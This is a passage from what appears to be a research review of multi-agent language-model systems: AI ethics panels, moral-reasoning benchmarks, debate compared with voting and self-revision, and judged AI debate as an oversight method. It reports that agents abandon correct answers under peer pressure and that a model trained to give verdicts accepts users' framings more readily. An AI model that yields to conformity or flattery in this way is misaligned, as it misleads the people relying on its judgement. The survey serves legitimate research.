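| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not a member |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not a member |
| Deontologist | Not a member | No withdrawal |
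| Legal arbiter | Not a member | Tie-break lottery |

The first panel argued mostly about taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The Catholic bioethicist considered this too close to intentional killing. The care ethicist argued that it would keep families and clinicians in dread and damage their trust in each other. The disability-rights advocate added that the survival scores underrate disabled patients, who may also recover more slowly. The nurse and the consequentialist wanted to reassess patients because doing so would save more people. The consequentialist estimated six to nine extra survivors and claimed that this gain outweighed the psychological harm to staff by about six to one.

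The second panel discussed the same issue in terms of law and duty. The legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else, and that doing so might breach the right to life. The deontologist argued that withdrawing the ventilator would use one patient as a means to save another. The deontologist also rejected the lottery, arguing that giving some groups extra tickets denies equal respect to the rest.

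Three of the four returning characters voted differently this time, although Zohny's abstract says all four changed their positions. The nurse now argued that a patient benefiting from a ventilator should not lose it for someone else's sake. The virtue ethicist described treatment as a covenant that the hospital must not break. The consequentialist calculated that lawsuits, staff departures and lost public trust outweighed the extra survivors. The tie-break lottery won 4–2 again, but the disability-rights advocate was the only character in both majorities.

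Both majorities may have relied on a misreading of the tie-break lottery rule. The lottery's supporters on both panels praised it for ruling out withdrawal for reallocation, but the written rule doesn't mention withdrawal. A role that checked arguments against the text of the rules, like the analytical role in the hospital example, might have caught this.

### What two debates can establish

Zohny concludes that the choice of members can materially change the outcome. In these debates, the votes changed but the winning rule didn't. Zohny ran each panel only once, and the nurse might have switched even if the original panel had met again. The transcripts offer some evidence that the new members mattered, since the consequentialist started counting legal costs only when a legal arbiter was on the panel. Separating this influence from chance would require running each panel many times.

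A case demonstration can show that a system can produce a particular argument. A real committee can use the legal arbiter's claim about English authority if a lawyer confirms it, whatever its source. Such checks are necessary because the care ethicist cited two studies incorrectly and the consequentialist's figures were not based on any data. A demonstration can't show how often the system produces useful arguments, or whether a single prompt would have produced the same ones.

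It also can't show why the same rule won twice. The tie-break lottery may be easy to defend from many standpoints, or o3 may favour it, as Zohny acknowledges. Models differ in their default verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". GPT-4.1's first verdict cleared the person asking in 79% to 85% of cases, against about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The sample was also large enough to measure how often disagreement lasts, and between 9.4% and 17.4% of debates, depending on the pair, ended without agreement after four rounds.

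### Who picks the panel

The first panel's votes already show how much the choice of members can affect the result. The four characters who sat on both panels split 2–2, so the other two members decided the result, and both opposed withdrawal. If those two had instead been characters who cared mainly about the number of survivors, the panel would probably have voted 4–2 for reassessment. Anyone who can predict how characters will vote can pick a panel that reaches the result they want, and the transcript will still read like an open debate.

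A human committee's recommendations can also depend on who its members are, but nobody can rerun a human committee with different members. The eight characters that Zohny wrote could form 28 different panels of six, and running them all would show which recommendations depend on the membership. It wouldn't reveal perspectives that nobody thought to include. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post, Zohny gives the example of an indigenous health advocate, without whom certain injustices might never come up.

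### Reporting disagreement as a result

In KITA AI, a system released in September 2026, a model proposes characters to represent the people a policy would affect, each with a demographic profile and a value system (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Choosing the characters is a separate step because no later step can add a perspective that was left out. Users can also specify the characters themselves.

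The characters then propose policies and object to one another's arguments. Each objection must quote the argument it targets, and an objection that gets no reply counts as conceded. The program turns the exchange into a graph of arguments and computes which proposals survive. Treating an unanswered objection as conceded is convenient for a program, but people often ignore an objection because it is weak.

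If the characters don't converge, KITA AI reports the disagreement and the reasons for each position. It can also evaluate the proposals under several value systems, including philosophical traditions and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. For a hospital writing a policy on near misses, the report might show that the characters agree on the facts but disagree about whether avoiding distress can justify silence. The hospital would then know that more factual research won't settle the question.

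The system can replay a past policy debate using only web sources from before the decision. The model might have learned the real outcome in training, so another mode changes the scenario and checks whether the proposals change accordingly. The paper describes these tests but gives no results, so it remains unclear whether the reported disagreements match those of the people affected. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn users not to treat the output as a public consultation.

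### Scoring moral reasoning

Benchmarks can measure how well models handle the parts of this work. *MoReBench* uses dilemmas from three sources: everyday requests for advice, decisions that an AI agent might face alone, and published ethics cases. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, and another reviewed them.

A reasoning trace scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the opposite. For example, if a dilemma had three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, a trace that met only the first would get 3 points for meeting it and 3 for not meeting the negative one. That is 6 of 8 points, a score of 75.

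The model judge, GPT-oss-120b, was compared with human labels using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches. It scored at least 76% for every model and type of dilemma checked. GPT-5 reached 77% but cost about 80 times as much.

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria (%) | Average satisfied by 14 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6 | 52.7 |
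| Clear reasoning | 13.1 | 53.6 |
| Logical integration of considerations | 24.2 | 47.9 |
| Helpful outcome | 16.1 | 50.1 |
| Harmless outcome | 7.9 | 81.1 |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at anything else. They did worst at weighing considerations against each other, which a synthesis step has to do. The paper's text gives a score of 41.5% for this weighing, but the individual models' scores average 47.9%. Claude models often ended with a "nuanced compromise" instead of practical steps, and met only 32% to 39% of the criteria for a helpful outcome.

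Longer traces tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. This may be why the smallest model came first in three of the five model families. Systems with several roles would probably score higher for the same reason.

A separate set of 150 dilemmas tests whether models can reason within an assigned theory. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and the best model scored 74.7%. The dilemmas or criteria for some theories may be harder. But if models do reason better within some theories, a model that plays every member of a panel will argue better for those theories, even when each theory has one seat and one vote.

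*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* disputes the low scores. Its researchers asked models to write grading criteria for 100 of the dilemmas instead of discussing the dilemmas. Three leading models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human-written criteria, while their ordinary answers scored 68.2% to 71.9%. The paper also found that 44% of the human-written criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting them raised scores by 18.4 points on average.

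So models seem able to produce many considerations that they leave out of ordinary answers, and a system with several standpoints could elicit these. However, asking for a list of criteria elicited them without assigning the model any roles. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them.

### Training a model to argue from five theories

The Google DeepMind study *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to confirm that each, as encoded, allowed a person to fulfil either of two duties but not both. They paired each dilemma with each of five ethical theories (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which gave 780 prompts.

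For each prompt, a small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments from the assigned theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and reinforcement learning rewarded the winning arguments. Before training, the researchers had checked the model's judgement on pairs of arguments that people had rated. When people strongly preferred one argument, the model chose it 93% of the time, excluding pairs on which its choice was inconsistent. It did little better than chance on pairs where people were nearly split.

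They then tested the trained model on moral questions from other benchmarks.

| Behaviour (% of cases) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

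The model became more decisive, but its judgement did not improve, and users' framing swayed it more easily. A doctor who asked how to avoid upsetting the parents over nothing might get a firmer argument for silence than before. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes its premises from the prompt because they are easiest to find there, though they have not tested this explanation. Prompting can also have this effect. Four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt cut the order effect to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

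Training also pushed the answers for all five theories towards the same confident style, which used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. Answers to Kantian prompts even used less Kantian vocabulary than before. Rewarding persuasive arguments may therefore make perspectives harder to tell apart.

The study trained one small model once in each of three set-ups, and the same split between consistency and judgement appeared in all three. Each answer argued from a single theory, so the study didn't test what happens when a system weighs the theories against each other.

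### The case for these systems and the objections

The main arguments for these systems are that they make conflicts visible and don't impose a single moral theory. ADEPT's second panel supports the first claim. The disability-rights advocate valued the extra lottery tickets as a small step towards equity, while the deontologist rejected the lottery because of them. A single answer recommending "a fair lottery" would have hidden this disagreement. It is less clear that the systems avoid imposing a theory, because the choice of standpoints and the method of combining them can also impose one.

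Critics can fairly call the lists of theories arbitrary. MoReBench's set includes two theories based on agreement and leaves out care ethics. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a system for teaching ethics through group discussion, includes care ethics among its three standpoints but not utilitarianism. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that all five of their theories come from Western philosophy.

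Diamond tries to avoid arbitrariness by deriving PRISM's list of worldviews from a theory of the brain, in which six systems generate reflexes and people learn to override them in a fixed order. Overriding none, one, two and so on up to six gives seven worldviews, which Diamond argues would cover human moral thinking if the theory is right. The number depends on the fixed order, because overriding the systems independently would give 64 combinations. The categories are also very broad. PRISM's social worldview follows the norms of a group, but a Catholic bioethicist and an English lawyer belong to groups with different norms.

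Designers can reply that every list is open to this objection, and that users can challenge a visible list more easily than a model's unstated defaults. ADEPT, for example, stores its characters in plain text files that anyone can edit. The reply is a good one if users actually change the list and compare the results.

Another objection is that the synthesis hides a value choice. Diamond asked for a definite yes or no on whether the United States should have vaccine mandates. An ordinary model declined to choose, while PRISM answered yes and listed its assumptions, including respect for personal autonomy. Diamond considers this more decisive answer an improvement. But despite mentioning autonomy, it still rejects the view that no public benefit justifies compulsory vaccination. ADEPT's majority vote also contains a value choice, because it gives every character an equal say with no argument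 that they deserve one.

The best reply is to let users make this choice openly. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which users set the adjudicator's ethical framework and can study how different frameworks affect the conclusions. KITA AI's separate reports for each value system serve a similar purpose. Both designs still require a value judgement, but they make clear who is responsible for it.

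Roles may also be caricatures of the ethical theories they represent. *OMIT the Action* (2026) uses a panel of five philosophical characters to help construct its moral scenarios. The utilitarian must answer yes or no, justify the answer in one or two sentences, and not use duties, virtues, relationships or contracts as primary reasons. Actual utilitarians often defend promises and family ties because of the well-being they produce, and many would ask for more facts before answering. Zohny similarly suspects that ADEPT's deontologist was more rigid than a human negotiator would be.

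A simplified character can still be useful in teaching, because students can easily see how its premises lead to its conclusion. Designers can also check whether characters are faithful to the theories they represent. *Ethics Training Agents* set three agreed ideas for each character to contribute at every stage, and began its main experiment only after pilot participants reported that the characters represented their perspectives consistently. Caricatures are usually very consistent, so they could pass that check too. A stricter test would be to ask people who hold a view whether they would defend it with the character's arguments.

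## Discussion compared with voting and self-revision

In ADEPT and KITA AI, characters respond to one another's arguments, on the assumption that this improves the outcome. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on mathematics, logic and multiple-choice questions, so their results concern accuracy rather than coverage or reasoning about values.

Multi-agent debate could raise accuracy even if the discussion itself doesn't help. It collects several answers to the same question, as majority voting does. It also gives each copy of the model another attempt, as does self-revision, in which a copy reconsiders its own answer without seeing any others. Only debate lets the copies read each other's reasoning, so comparing it with voting and self-revision is a better test of discussion than comparing it with a single answer.

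### The procedure

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the procedure for *N* copies of a model, which researchers call agents:

1. Each agent *i* answers the question *x* alone. Call this answer *y*ᵢ(0).
2. In round *t*, the program collects *R*ᵢ(*t*), the answers from round *t* − 1 that agent *i* can see, including its own.
3. The agent writes a new answer, *y*ᵢ(*t*) = *D*(*x*, *R*ᵢ(*t*)), where *D* is a call to the model with the debate prompt.
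4. After *T* rounds, the program returns the most frequent of the agents' final answers.

If *T* = 0, no agent reads anything from the others and the procedure is a plain majority vote, so comparing *T* = 0 with *T* = 2 shows what two rounds of exchange add.

In decentralised debate, every agent sees every other agent's answer, while in sparse debate each agent sees only some of them. In centralised debate, one agent reads all the answers and writes the updated one. A debate can end with a vote, but Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, lists two common alternatives: letting a judge decide, or continuing the discussion until no agent disagrees.

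### Why voting helps

In Choi, Zhu and Li's mathematical model, each agent's beliefs are a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as its parameters, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities that add up to one. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. On average, the chance of each answer is its number divided by the total. An agent with beliefs (3, 2), where the first number belongs to the right answer, is right with probability 3/5.

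If five such agents vote, the majority is right when at least three of them are. The probability of this is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68, which is eight percentage points higher than for a single agent, although no agent has improved.

For a general guarantee, let *K* be the number of possible answers and Δ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. If *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², then

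P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²).

This bound approaches 1 as *N* grows, even if the right answer has a probability below one half, as long as it is the most likely answer. But the bound is very loose. In the example, Δ is 0.2 and *K* is 2, so the bound applies only when there are more than 50 agents. With 101 agents, it guarantees a probability of 0.16, while the actual probability is about 0.98. A separate bound for agents that are right more than half the time, 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²), gives 0.87.

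Voting amplifies whichever answer is most likely, so it makes results worse when that answer is wrong. If each of the five agents were right with probability 0.4, the vote would be right with probability 0.32.

### Why exchanging answers adds nothing on average

In the model, each agent reads the other answers and adds one to its number for an answer each time that answer appears. If three of the five agents were right, every agent's numbers change from (3, 2) to (6, 4). The table shows every possible result of one round.

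| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer | Probability that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.942 |

The expected number of right answers is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, the same as before.

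This holds for any starting beliefs. Let *S* be the sum of an agent's numbers and *p* its belief in the right answer, so that its number for the right answer is *Sp*. If it reads *n* answers from agents with the same belief, on average *np* of them are right. Its expected new belief is (*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A single discussion may move the agents towards or away from the right answer, but their average belief in it over many discussions stays at *p*.

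The theorem is about each agent's belief, not the final vote, which gets slightly worse in this example. Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 0.667 for the vote after the exchange, compared with 0.683 for a vote before it. After the exchange, an unlucky first round misleads all five agents at once, so the second vote can't average out that error.

### What the proof assumes

The agents in this model count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Suppose five agents consider whether amoxicillin is safe for the child with the penicillin allergy. Four answer yes, and the fifth answers no because amoxicillin is a penicillin. An agent that only counts answers would move towards yes, but one that understood the fifth agent's reason would change its answer to no, however many others disagreed.

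The theorem describes what would happen if the content of the messages made no difference, so it doesn't prove that discussion is useless. Expected accuracy rises with each round if agents give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and falls if they do the opposite.

The proof also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. This is true when identical agents all see one another, but it can fail in other layouts. Suppose three agents are arranged in a line, so that each sees only its own answer and its neighbors' answers. Each starts with beliefs (1, 1), and only the first gives the right answer. The first agent sees one right and one wrong answer and stays at 0.5, the middle one sees all three answers and drops to 0.4, and the last sees two wrong answers and drops to 0.25. The middle agent's belief is above the group's average of about 0.38, so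 it is expected to fall in the next round. If the agents start with different beliefs but all see one another, individual beliefs can drift, but the pooled belief stays constant in expectation as long as the numbers in each agent's belief add up to the same total.

Choi and colleagues compared the theorem with real debates and found the agents' average accuracy "essentially flat" over five rounds. That is a fair description of some tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on commonsense questions went from 82.3% in the first round to 83.4% in the fifth, but in formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, the agents averaged 81.4% working alone and only 54.0% in the first round. A martingale's expected value stays constant, so the exchange seems to have done harm on arithmetic, where accuracy dropped 27 points when discussion began.

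### Debate and voting on the same questions

The main experiment used five agents and seven test sets, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two sets) and judgements about which of two texts is more helpful and harmless.

| Average accuracy (%) | One agent | Best of nine debate variants | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
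| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting beats even the best debate variant, although picking that variant after seeing the results favours debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, six of the nine debate variants did worse than a single agent. Longer discussions didn't help. Decentralised debate averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five.

Voting's lead with Qwen2.5-7B comes entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics, where it scored 99.0% and 94.0%, compared with 76.0% and 88.7% for the best debate variant. On the other five tests, debate led by an average of 1.3 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting led on those five as well, by 1.5 points. The case for voting is therefore strongest for calculations, where agents make different mistakes and their wrong answers split the vote.

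Voting and debate scored closer together with stronger models. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate variant scored 94.0%, and they tied on one of the commonsense tests. With three GPT-4 agents, the best debate result was within about a point of the voting result on each of the four tests used.

The method used to extract answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On school mathematics, Choi and colleagues first extracted Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the method from Du and colleagues' 2023 study of debate, and debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they had the agents write their final answers in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older method sometimes marked correct answers as wrong because it couldn't find them in the text. Some of the early gains from debate may have come from answers that were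 easier to extract.

The researchers also tried to stop agents from abandoning correct answers during the discussion. In one version, an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This raised the average after five rounds of decentralised debate from 70.8% to 82.9%. However, this version requires the answer key, so it can't be used in practice, and some of the gain comes from giving agents several attempts and keeping any correct answer. Two other versions use the majority answer instead of the key. In one, agents that agree with the last majority keep their answers. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise writes a new one. These two versions scored 75.2% and 75.8%, below the 76.9% for voting without discussion.

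Agents with varied roles were an exception on one test. On 272 medical questions, agents with roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer scored 84.2% when they debated and 82.4% when they voted, a difference of five questions. Debate also scored higher on this test without roles, 81.6% to 79.4%, so the roles may have improved both methods without making discussion more useful. On school mathematics, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and 89.0% in its best debate.

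### Self-revision and irrelevant text

Comparing debate with a vote doesn't test whether debate is better than revising alone, because agents that only vote get no second attempt. Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with self-revision, using teams of ten copies of a small model. Every team answered, revised twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer and the answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-revision condition, it saw only its own answer. Another condition replaced the other agents' messages with reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

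One of the two tests, GSM-Hard, consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, has multiple-choice questions on college mathematics and physics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Computation is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Test and model | Single answer (%) | Debate (%) | Unrelated text (%) | Self-revision (%) | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, self-revision |
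|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

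Debate never ranked first, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision. For Llama-3.1-8B, the differences in accuracy between debate and self-revision were small enough to be due to chance.

The first row shows why a single answer is a poor baseline. Debate more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM-Hard, but reading about unrelated problems improved it even more. The prompt had limited the first answer to four lines, so any procedure that gave the agents more attempts was likely to help.

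Most of the extra tokens used in debate are input tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B generated about as many tokens in the debate as in self-revision, but took in 15,812 input tokens instead of 3,060. Input grows with the number of agents times the number of messages each one sees. Showing each agent two messages instead of nine cut the total to 8,251 tokens, and accuracy was 59.7%, no worse than in the full debate.

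A single agent that is allowed to write more and told to check its work can use even fewer tokens. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B set up this way scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens, which matches self-revision with about a tenth of the tokens. On GSM-Hard, the same approach scored only 43.5%, well below debate, so it isn't a general substitute for a team.

These results depend on the settings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made the sampling more random, Qwen2.5-7B's self-revision score on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate scored 61.7%. The limit on response length mattered more. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82.2% of Ministral-3-8B's final-round debate responses on MMLU-Hard broke off before stating an answer, and debate trailed self-revision by 26.3 points. A limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3.3 points. The same model's poor result on GSM-Hard has a different cause, because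 almost all of its responses there were complete.

### Agents that abandon right answers

On GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B agents that had the right answer gave it up 70.0% of the time after reading the others' messages. In 100 cases, a Ministral team solved a problem by self-revision but failed it by debate. In 56 of these cases, most of the agents were right before the discussion.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found the same problem in mixed teams. The study formed ten different teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared each team's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the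 other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else on the team shared it. This can be reasonable, because an agent that can't judge the arguments should treat disagreement from two others as evidence that it is wrong. But switching does harm when those two share an error, as copies of one model often do.

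Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce the switching with an incentive. Political scientists have found that survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions when they earn money for being right. The researchers therefore told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The payoff was only described in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of how training with real rewards would affect switching.

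The prompts may also encourage agents to switch answers. Wynn and colleagues asked agents to use the others' reasoning as advice and give "an updated answer", which suggests that the original answer needs changing. Bertalanič and Fortuna warned agents that the others might be wrong and told them to update or keep their answers, but debate still did no better than self-revision.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of agents in the main experiments adopted the majority's answer, but this figure can overstate conformity because it appears to include agents that held that answer all along. In the condition with unrelated text, the rate was about 25% on questions with four options, as expected by chance. Agreement within teams is a better measure. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, it rose from 58.4% before the discussion to 83.5% after it, compared with 73.0% after self-revision. On MMLU-Hard,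 it rose only from 87.2% to 90.1% after the discussion.

Switching rates can also be misleading, because they are shares of groups that may differ in size. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. About 60% of the answers were right to begin with, so the agents lost roughly 7.7 percentage points (12.9% of 60) and gained 7.6 (18.9% of 40), about the balance that the martingale result predicts.

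### Passing on only the disagreements

The strongest results for debate come from changing what the agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most messages in a debate repeat one another. Its reasoning starts with a formula for averaging correlated estimates, in which *N* estimates with correlation ρ between every pair are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand about 2. For the same reason, voting gains little from near-identical answers.

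In their method, an extra model call reads all the answers and selects those that differ most from one another and from the majority. The program passes these on unchanged, along with the result of the last vote and a score for how uncertain the model was about each answer. In one example, two of three agents got 117 on an arithmetic problem and the third got the correct answer, 124. In an ordinary debate, the team's answer stayed at 117. With the selection step, the agents that had answered 117 saw only the dissenting message, and the team changed its answer to 124.

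| Average over six tests, four agents (%) | Ordinary debate | Majority vote | Debate with message selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9 | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Message selection beats voting on average for all four models, and it did so again when each agent could read only some of the others' messages. This is evidence that exchange can help, but the margins are probably smaller than they look, because the researchers ran two rounds of debate and reported the better one, while voting produces only one result. Scores also vary between runs. The voting baseline shouldn't depend on who reads whose messages, yet its average for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 49.9% in one set of runs and 52.4% in the other. On school mathematics alone, it went from 49.4% to 60.4%. With that much variation, a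 lead of 1.1 points for Falcon3-7B means little.

It is also unclear how much the disagreement itself contributes. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3%. The score was 73.0% when Nguyen and colleagues had the selector keep similar answers, and 79.7% when it kept conflicting ones. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require preserving disagreement. It may have come from the uncertainty scores, the vote result in the prompt, or agents having less to read.

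Mixing different models is another way to get answers that differ, but the results are uneven. When Wynn and colleagues teamed one of each of their three models, the team improved by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on school mathematics but lost 1.2 on commonsense questions. In a single run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with self-revision. On MMLU-Hard, the same team scored 48.0% with debate and 54.5% with self-revision.

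### When debate is worth calling

Debate might be worth using on some questions even if voting is better overall. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens. On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.7% with a single answer, 40.3% with voting and 43.7% with debate. Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3%, 49.0% and 47.0%, respectively.

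Someone who always knew which method would get a question right could reach 57.7% with Llama and 62.7% with Ministral, about 14 points above the best single method. Part of this gap is luck, because three runs of the same method would also disagree on some questions, and choosing the right run each time would raise the score. The study doesn't compare the gap with the gain from repeated runs of one method, so the real benefit of choosing between methods is unknown.

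A practical system has to choose a method for each question without access to the correct answer. A simple rule is to vote first and start a debate only if all three samples differ. This rule scored 1.3 points higher than the best single method for Llama and 1.7 points higher for Ministral, but these gains could be due to chance. More complicated rules that used question length and other signals did no better.

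The results suggest that discussion helps when the initial answers all differ. When all three of Llama's samples differed, the vote was right on 16% of questions and debate on 35%. When the samples agreed or split two to one, debate was slightly worse than the vote. This is probably because three different answers give a vote no majority, while models in a debate can still compare their reasons.

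Debate can also help when all the votes agree. Of the 47 questions on which debate corrected Llama's vote, 17 (36%) had unanimous wrong votes, although the paper's abstract gives 66%. Hu and colleagues tried to find such cases by asking Llama for a reason its answer might be wrong, then asking whether to change or keep the answer. Llama changed its answer in all 127 unanimous cases, whether the original was right or wrong, so its responses couldn't show when a debate would help.

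Better ways of counting votes are also an alternative to debate. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) took 128 samples per question from a very small model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. A group keeps most of its vote for its own answer if its samples agree, and passes more of it to groups with similar written reasoning if they don't. On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, this scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups. The 1.5-point gain is similar to some gains reported for debate, although the model generated each sample without seeing the others.

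### Small models and current frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The best current models are far more capable, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how those models would perform.

Debate still scored lower than self-revision when Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They ran it on 100 GSM-Hard problems, three times each, and debate scored 58.6% while self-revision scored 63.0%. No team changed its answer on any problem between the second and third rounds.

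Training in step-by-step reasoning may matter more. Qwen3-8B, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, changed its answers much less often than the other small models. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, ten copies scored 86% by voting, 87% by self-revision and 90% by debate. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, slightly below voting and self-revision at 73.0% and 73.6%. Debate's lead of three or four questions on MMLU-Hard is weak evidence that it works better. It also used 21,472 tokens there, while a single copy scored 85% with 1,473.

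Some of the findings should apply to models of any size. Agents that read more messages need more computation, and extra copies of a model add little if they make the same mistakes. Stronger models may not abandon right answers as often, because that depends on how well they can tell a good argument from a bad one. The existing tests can't settle this. Three GPT-4 agents already scored 99.7% on the arithmetic questions by voting, which leaves almost nothing for discussion to improve.

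Harder tasks could favour discussion if agents can check one another's claims, for instance by running a program. Wrong answers would then be easier to refute than right ones, and the balance behind the martingale result would no longer hold. The agents in these experiments had no such tools and could only read what the others had written.

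## Debate before a judge

The agents in the experiments above cooperated, but in judged debate two models compete to persuade a judge who could not settle the question alone. Irving and colleagues meant such debates mainly to provide training rewards, not to be read by people.

### The rules and an example

Both models see the question and state their answers before arguing. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If the claim is true, models trained to win should learn to open with the correct answer, and developers can then use that answer without running the debate.

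In a small version of an example from the 2018 paper, the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The correct answer is 25, but one debater, Alice, counts 91 as a prime and answers 26. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all 100. The rules require Alice to say how many of her 26 primes are in each half of the range. The other debater, Bob, picks the half he disputes, and Alice then splits her count for that half in the same way.

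| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 and 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 and 5 | 76–100 |
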